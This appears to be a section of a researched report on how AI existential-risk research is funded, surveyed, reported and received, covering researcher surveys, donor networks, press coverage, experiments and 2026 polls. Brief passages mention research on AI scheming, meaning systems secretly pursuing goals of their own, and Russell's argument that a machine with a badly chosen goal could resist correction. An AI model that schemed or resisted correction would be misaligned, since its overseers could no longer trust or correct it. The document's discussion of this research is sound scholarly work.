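Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the longest series of surveys on extreme risk. For the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), her team wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 21 percent replied. The respondents resembled a sample of 399 non-respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six venues and offered them payment. About 15 percent, or 2,778, replied.

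In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents estimated the chance that advanced AI would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as the example. Each respondent also received one of three more specific questions. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely this outcome was to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI. The third repeated the first but covered only the next 100 years.

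The median answers to the three versions of the question were 5 percent, 10 percent and 5 percent. The 10 percent is odd because it covers only extinction through loss of control of AI, which should be no more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, but the mismatch suggests that few had a precise number in mind. The results are better read as "unlikely but not negligible" than as a measurement of the risk.

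*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London. In mid-2024 the team invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take part, and it analyzed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, while 5.1 percent concerned hype.

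| Year | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 400 authors from two conferences | Chance of extremely bad long-run effects | Median 5% |
| 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | Chance of human extinction or similar | Median at least 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | Chance of human extinction or similar | Medians of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | The one thing that most worries you about AI | Existential risk, 3.4% |

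The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fake news, which already exists. The 3.4 percent also leaves out some related worries. Adding answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment raises the total to about 10 percent. The total for bias, privacy, inequality and concentrated power, the usual subjects of AI ethics, is about 16 percent. Both totals are upper limits, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. Most researchers named something else, such as malicious use or lost jobs.

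Each team has criticized the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's survey treats researchers as forecasters and comes from an organization focused on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of the people who answered a first question reached the end. Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5 percent, so committed activists cannot explain that figure. AI Impacts faults the London survey for its response rate, which was 7.6 percent counting everyone who started but only about 4 percent counting the responses analyzed. Grace's surveys are probably the better guide to how likely researchers think extinction is, while the London survey better shows what they worry about unprompted, because its question did not mention extinction.

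The London survey also asked how fast AI development should go. Four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent favored it (Tech Brew, 2025). Researchers may have become more cautious since then. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so the figures do not measure a trend exactly, but slowing or stopping is a stronger demand than not going as fast as possible. Grace also ran her survey in 2024, although her FAQ listed the results as still to come.

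### Partnerships or progress in AI?

In Grace's surveys, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, the year Russell's center opened, and 5 percent again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was unchanged despite the partnerships and the rapid progress of those seven years. However, the surveys began after Bostrom's book and the Future of Life Institute's open letter, so they would not show any effect those had already had. Many of the 2023 respondents were also new to the field.

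Partnerships might still change the minds of people they reach. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts know little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who know least are the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn about it. Grace found that people who had barely considered the issue gave the usual estimate of 5 percent, which makes it less likely that learning has a large effect on concern.

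University events have the same self-selection problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a version of Grace's extinction question. Even before the event began, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, roughly ten times that of the AI researchers. Organizers would be badly misled if they judged scientific opinion by their audience.

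Progress in AI probably explains most of the recent rise in the standing of AI risk research. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes the alarm of September 2026 to a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers about self-improving AI. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also said that companies might be close to automating AI research.

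The partnerships contributed mainly by having work ready when interest grew. A computer scientist who became worried after using ChatGPT could find papers to read, a few professors to consult and students who already knew the subject. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing computer science departments that had donor-funded safety research before ChatGPT with similar departments that did not. If safety publications grew at about the same rate in both groups afterward, the partnerships would deserve little of the credit.

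### The Ahmed study

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offer a more critical account in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. According to CITP, the Princeton technology policy center where the researchers worked together, they analyzed four sites: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. The qualitative study describes how ideas develop and spread at these sites but does not try to measure their effects.

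Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". Its members now work throughout technology companies, universities and policy organizations, and Ahmed and colleagues think this guarantees them a continuing say in the global debate about AI. Forecasting illustrates how their presence in these institutions could matter. Grace's surveys measure concern about extinction, but they have also led thousands of AI researchers to estimate its likelihood, and the results then circulate as expert opinion.

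The study is more convincing about how the community works than about how much influence it has. Knowing where members work is not enough to establish which decisions they changed. Other fields also have forums, career advice and prizes, so without a comparison it is hard to say what is unusual about AI safety. The study deliberately mostly excludes the AI ethics community, so it cannot show whether that community spreads its ideas in similar ways. Ahmed was previously a researcher at the AI Now Institute, which belongs to the ethics side. This does not discredit the findings, but it is as relevant as a safety researcher's source of funding.

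The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's introduction, according to which the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. If so, publishing in them is an imperfect test for AI safety research too.

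Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, relies on the study to argue more broadly that this culture drives much of today's AI research and policymaking. Wang also calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough that different groups can cooperate on it without agreeing on what it means. This may partly explain the subject's new standing, since a scientist can support AI safety while thinking mainly of unreliable software or discrimination, without accepting claims about existential risk.

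### Insularity and peer review

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that the AI safety field gave up academia's checks on research when it built its own institutions. A newcomer can now learn the subject, get funding and publish without leaving the community. Transformer objects that a small group of similar people now judges most of the work, so ideas get too little scrutiny and research clusters around a few topics.

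The AI Alignment Forum, a selective website for technical discussion, illustrates the problem. New members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by posting good work on the related forum LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. Academic journals also rely on insiders, but an editor can send a paper to a critic whom the author has never met.

Transformer also cites a paper on scheming research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. The paper compares this research with ape-language studies from fifty years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behavior. It warns that a small, tight-knit group wrote most of the scheming studies and may be inclined to see "rogue" behavior. The critics take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments.

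Transformer's funding is not a strong reason to distrust this argument. Coefficient Giving funds much of the field that the article criticizes, so the outlet had more reason to soften the criticism than to exaggerate it. A bigger weakness is that the article relies mostly on interviews and does not show that AI safety papers contain more errors than peer-reviewed work in the rest of machine learning.

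The usual reply is that peer review is too slow. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to spend on writing. Peer review in computer science also has other problems. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have had ChatGPT do their reviews that a major conference publicly condemned the practice. Mainstream researchers, too, post their papers online before review.

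Speed is a good reason to publish before review but not to skip it, because a researcher can post a paper today and, with some extra writing, submit it to a conference next month. The reasons Krueger heard also had little to do with slow conferences. People told him that they didn't know how to write the papers, that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

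*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of standards that would apply to safety research wherever it appears. Navaie argues that safety researchers need stronger evidence than other AI researchers because they have to show that a system will not do something terrible, even rarely. The code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty. It also has four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can withhold dangerous details or company secrets while still letting someone check their work.

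Navaie tested part of the argument on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Navaie scored the papers alone, and with a sample this small, the true share with such checks could be as high as 28 percent. The test is also somewhat unfair, since other teams usually replicate a result after its publication. It had no matching sample of ordinary machine learning papers, so it cannot show that AI safety's separate institutions explain the lack of checks.

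Navaie recognizes that a researcher who adopts the code when others don't would be at a disadvantage, because the extra checks take time that competitors can spend on new papers. Funders and conferences could remove that disadvantage by asking everyone to follow the code. In a field with one dominant donor, a grant condition might work faster than persuasion, though it would give that donor more control over how scientists work.

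### When the partner's reputation hurts

A mission-driven partner can also hurt a researcher's standing. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some claims there lead established academics to conclude that its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and feel most confident. The forum has also hosted posts about transhumanism and eugenics. An academic who cites a good result from LessWrong may have to defend the website before anyone considers the result.

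The survey research has had similar trouble. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, read the questions in Grace's 2023 survey and declined to take part. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. Dietterich had accepted a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a mission-driven funder, in 2015, so he was not hostile to safety research or its donors.

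Refusals like his probably did not distort the survey much. A very small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents, or about 8.5 percent of everyone invited, stayed away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts the share is that high. If all of them would have put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the overall median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which was still 5 percent. The damage to the survey's reputation may be greater, because O'Donovan and colleagues mention the organization's focus on existential risk when explaining why they distrust its findings.

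Senior researchers can bear this most easily. Russell had a chair and a famous textbook before he opened his center. A doctoral student applying for a first academic job has only a few papers, and a hiring committee that dislikes the student's funder can choose someone else without giving that reason. Such decisions leave little evidence, so nobody knows how common they are, but they are probably becoming less common, at least in computer science. Naomi Saphra, who compared academics' suspicion of the field to their suspicion of religious recruiters, also told Transformer that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that academia is "not hurting for students".

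## How the press, lawmakers and the public have received the work

Lawmakers and voters rarely read research papers on AI risk. They hear the arguments from reporters and expert witnesses, who may mention a researcher's university, the donor who paid for the work, or neither.

### From Berkeley to the Senate

Stuart Russell had argued for years that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal could resist correction. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and the letter made headlines around the world. On July 25 he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. That month the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction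 from AI should be a global priority.

Academic affiliation probably mattered most at the hearing. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sold AI, so a senator could suspect him of exaggerating its power or seeking rules that suited the company. Russell and Bengio could give similar warnings without raising that suspicion. The poll is weaker evidence of academic influence, since voters could agree without having heard of either professor. When Harvard undergraduates answered the same question in 2024, only about 40 percent of the 273 respondents agreed, so studying at a famous university does not reliably make people more worried.

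*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, found that Americans trusted university researchers and the US military most to develop AI. About half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in each, and far fewer trusted Facebook. This doesn't show that the public believes academics' warnings about AI. The survey was also a product of the partnerships, because Dafoe ran the AI governance program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

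The label may lend less credibility once people learn who funds the work. In September 2023 Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testified before another Senate subcommittee with Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". A month later Brendan Bordelon of Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which presented both organizations as part of a network funded by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $42 million in 2021, on top of its launch grant, and had given RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

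Bordelon introduced two of the network's main critics, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, as researchers at Berkeley and Brown, but largely used the donor's name in place of Georgetown's. That was natural for a story about a donor, but it could leave readers thinking that only the critics' side included professors.

### Coverage from 2006 to 2024

The San Francisco Chronicle previewed the 2006 summit that Stanford hosted, but most other surviving accounts of it come from blogs. Reporters who covered the later summits were often amused. In Forbes in 2009, Courtney Boyd Myers called the speakers "well-known tech soothsayers" and wrote that many computer scientists remained sceptical of the "cargo-cult enthusiasm" around the singularity. She still thought the speakers seemed to have people's best interests at heart.

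Bostrom's *Superintelligence* received more serious attention in 2014. Reporters could describe its author as an Oxford philosopher, and Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the book with taking worries about extinction from niche blogs to the New York Times bestseller list. Some academics thought it succeeded partly because it was vivid. One humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's book and a similar one by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had "wonderful stories", but that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest.

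The Future of Life Institute organized the letter that Russell signed in March 2023. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio was another leading signatory, but Reuters' headline began "Elon Musk and others urge AI pause". Within days, Reuters reported that several researchers objected to how the letter had used their work. It also reported, citing a European Union register, that Musk's foundation was the institute's main funder, though Vitalik Buterin had given the institute far more in cryptocurrency in 2021.

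That May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely, and Bengio were listed first among the signatories, followed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The BBC's headline attributed the warning to "experts" and the New York Times' to "industry leaders". Neither headline mentioned Open Philanthropy, which Politico later reported had given the center $5.2 million in late 2022.

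The president of the European Commission quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament that September, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. Other politicians were less convinced. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords inquiry that called fears about human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The inquiry also said that catastrophic risks were less likely than near-term ones but that nobody could rule them out.

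Coverage became openly hostile when the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. The Guardian's headline was "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Its sister paper, the Observer, ran a longer article with a headline taken from Émile Torres's description of longtermism as "eugenics on steroids". The Observer had good reason to discuss Bostrom's racist email, but readers could easily have concluded that Oxford closed the institute because of it. The institute's troubles had begun well before the email resurfaced.

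The label "Musk-backed" was also misleading about the institute's funding. As with the pause letter, reporters named the most famous donor, although Open Philanthropy had given far more than Musk. Musk's money reached the institute mainly through the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants.

### The charge that donors manufactured concern

Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team and then founded an independent research institute, made an early version of the charge in Wired in November 2022, arguing that effective altruism's wealthy donors were promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. In her view, their money helped companies race to build ever larger models in the name of saving humanity, while people AI was already hurting got little attention.

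The Washington Post reported on universities' role in AI risk research in July 2023, in a story the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It quoted the plan for a new Stanford student group, whose founder wanted to "funnel" promising students into the field. To limit "reputational hazards", the founder would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". This makes it harder to defend campus groups as ordinary education, because those professors were the people best able to correct the group's mistakes.

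Politico criticized the use of privately funded fellows in congressional offices. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology experts to work in government. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and a fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Federal law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

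Critics also thought the donor's preferred policies would help AI companies. Alstott had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. Raji predicted that only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, could meet licensing rules. Both companies had ties to Open Philanthropy.

Others simplified the story as they repeated it. In Fortune four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that an organization backed by billionaires was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" exaggerated the secrecy of the fellowships, since Bordelon had found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website.

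In December 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches media coverage of technology, added up grants from funders linked to effective altruism and concluded in her newsletter that the movement had spent half a billion dollars on an "AI existential risk" ecosystem. The total was useful because it showed how many apparently separate organizations shared the same few donors. But it covered many years and many kinds of work, including technical research that few voters would ever hear about. The main funders now give about that much in a single year. The total also measured spending rather than its effect on opinion, and much of the concern about AI risk might have existed without the grants.

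### How defenders answered

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that the program did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and noted that some of its researchers stressed AI's present harms.

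These replies were only partly satisfying. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider people who shared its own interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy would not disclose its total spending on the fellows, though they could have published these figures with little difficulty. However, Bordelon's evidence showed that fellows had access to lawmakers, not that any fellow had changed a bill to suit a donor.

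Defenders also point out that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio had their own reasons to worry. The argument is older than any of these donors. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of recent predictions of doom, traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Donors cannot have manufactured a concern that scientists already had, but they could have amplified it, and they did pay for the organization that gathered the signatures in May 2023.

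Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge center on existential risk, replied to critics in the press in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). An editorial in Nature had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. As his title suggests, Price thinks that a danger with enormous consequences deserves attention even if it is fairly unlikely. That is a good reason to study the risk, but a weaker reason to put it at the top of a legislature's agenda, where other problems compete for limited time.

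The last common reply concerns industry money. Zwetsloot said that Congress needed more experts partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it. Industry spending has since grown much larger. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer. That money is for elections, and the network did not exist in 2023, so its spending does not excuse poor disclosure that year. But it weakens Raji's suggestion that safety rules would mainly benefit big AI companies, because some of the industry's leaders are spending heavily to oppose regulation.

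Safety advocates have also been less popular than one would expect from a successful influence campaign. Transformer, citing Politico, quotes a former Biden administration official who said that many on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", while people in Silicon Valley regard effective altruists as left-wing regulators.

### Experiments on extinction warnings

Critics such as Raji and Venkatasubramanian fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

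Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing different outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

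The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the study's many comparisons.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
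| Capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

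The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. Only the lower impact rating in the second experiment supports the critics. It disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger but had no British participants, so a difference between the two countries could explain some of the change.

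The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not quickly make people less worried about other problems. They are weaker evidence about what Congress will do. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that lawmakers might give AI only "one shot" before moving on. A senator can remain worried about discrimination and still spend the available time on a bill about catastrophic risks.

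No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI while changing its source or funder. The nearest work concerns false news. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 people warning labels from a social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI system. All four reduced trust in false information, and the AI labels worked slightly better than the rest, especially among people who distrusted news organizations. The source of a warning can make some difference, but whether Oxford's name makes a warning about AI more credible, or Open Philanthropy's makes it less so, is still a guess. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by attributing one warning to a professor, a nonprofit or a company, and disclosing the funder to only some participants.

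The survey at Harvard in March 2026 came close to studying the effect of a partnership. Harvard's science division, its library and a local bookstore hosted a talk by Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Greg Kestin of the physics department put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The average rose by about six percentage points. Newcomers changed their estimates most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Nobody gave the same talk without Harvard's name, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the host from that of the arguments. Soares also co-wrote the study.

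Some advocates have concluded that warning about extinction is a poor way to reach a mass audience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Public opinion in 2026

In a late-September AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The survey's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

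That poll was about speed and control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, found that 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computing professor at Quinnipiac, noted that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm one another.

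Academic partnerships may have contributed to these attitudes, but other explanations are at least as good. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mention company leaders' calls for a slowdown and election fights over data centers. They interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks, a worry that doesn't depend on academic research. More than a billion people now use AI, so many voters have formed opinions from their own experience.

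The timing also suggests a political cause. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could read the same warnings from professors, so those alone do not explain the difference. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down is a likelier cause. Still, liberals generally trust universities more than conservatives do, so academic warnings might have persuaded liberals but not conservatives. A poll asking people where they first heard about the risk would help settle this.

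### Donors who pay for journalism

Donors now also fund the reporters who cover AI. In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, promised to spend $10 million on newsrooms and reporting projects by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the center as close to the AI safety movement. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR. NPR will also receive $250,000 for a desk that covers AI, politics and money. The new grants will usually be between $50,000 and $500,000, up from a previous maximum of $20,000.

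Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving provided 89 percent and Jaan Tallinn 8 percent. Both donors have also supported much of the university research that the center's reporters might cover.

The center says it doesn't let donors influence its decisions and doesn't interfere in newsrooms' decisions. It names everyone who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. These terms are better than those many university centers have published. They protect individual stories, but the center can still choose which subjects get a reporter, much as a research funder chooses topics. The center wants coverage of how AI companies and their political allies influence regulation. Coefficient Giving also tries to influence regulation, so an investigation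 of it by the NPR desk would be a good test of the arrangement. The center publishes Transformer, which has criticized AI safety as insular, and this is some evidence that it tolerates criticism of its donors' field.

AI companies fund journalism on a similar scale. In September OpenAI added $10 million to a fellowship program for local newsrooms, half of it in credits for OpenAI products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). It has also paid for the news site Axios to expand into new cities (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*). This money mostly helps newsrooms use AI or cover their communities, but it may make editors reluctant to offend OpenAI.

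Reporters who focus on present harms also have a backer in the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the center complained that large technology companies were "capturing media through grantmaking" and pushing "extinction narratives". Its nine new fellows will investigate surveillance, government use of AI and the building of data centers. Each can receive up to $25,000, for a total of at most $225,000 in direct support, less than half of what *Machine Gods* received.
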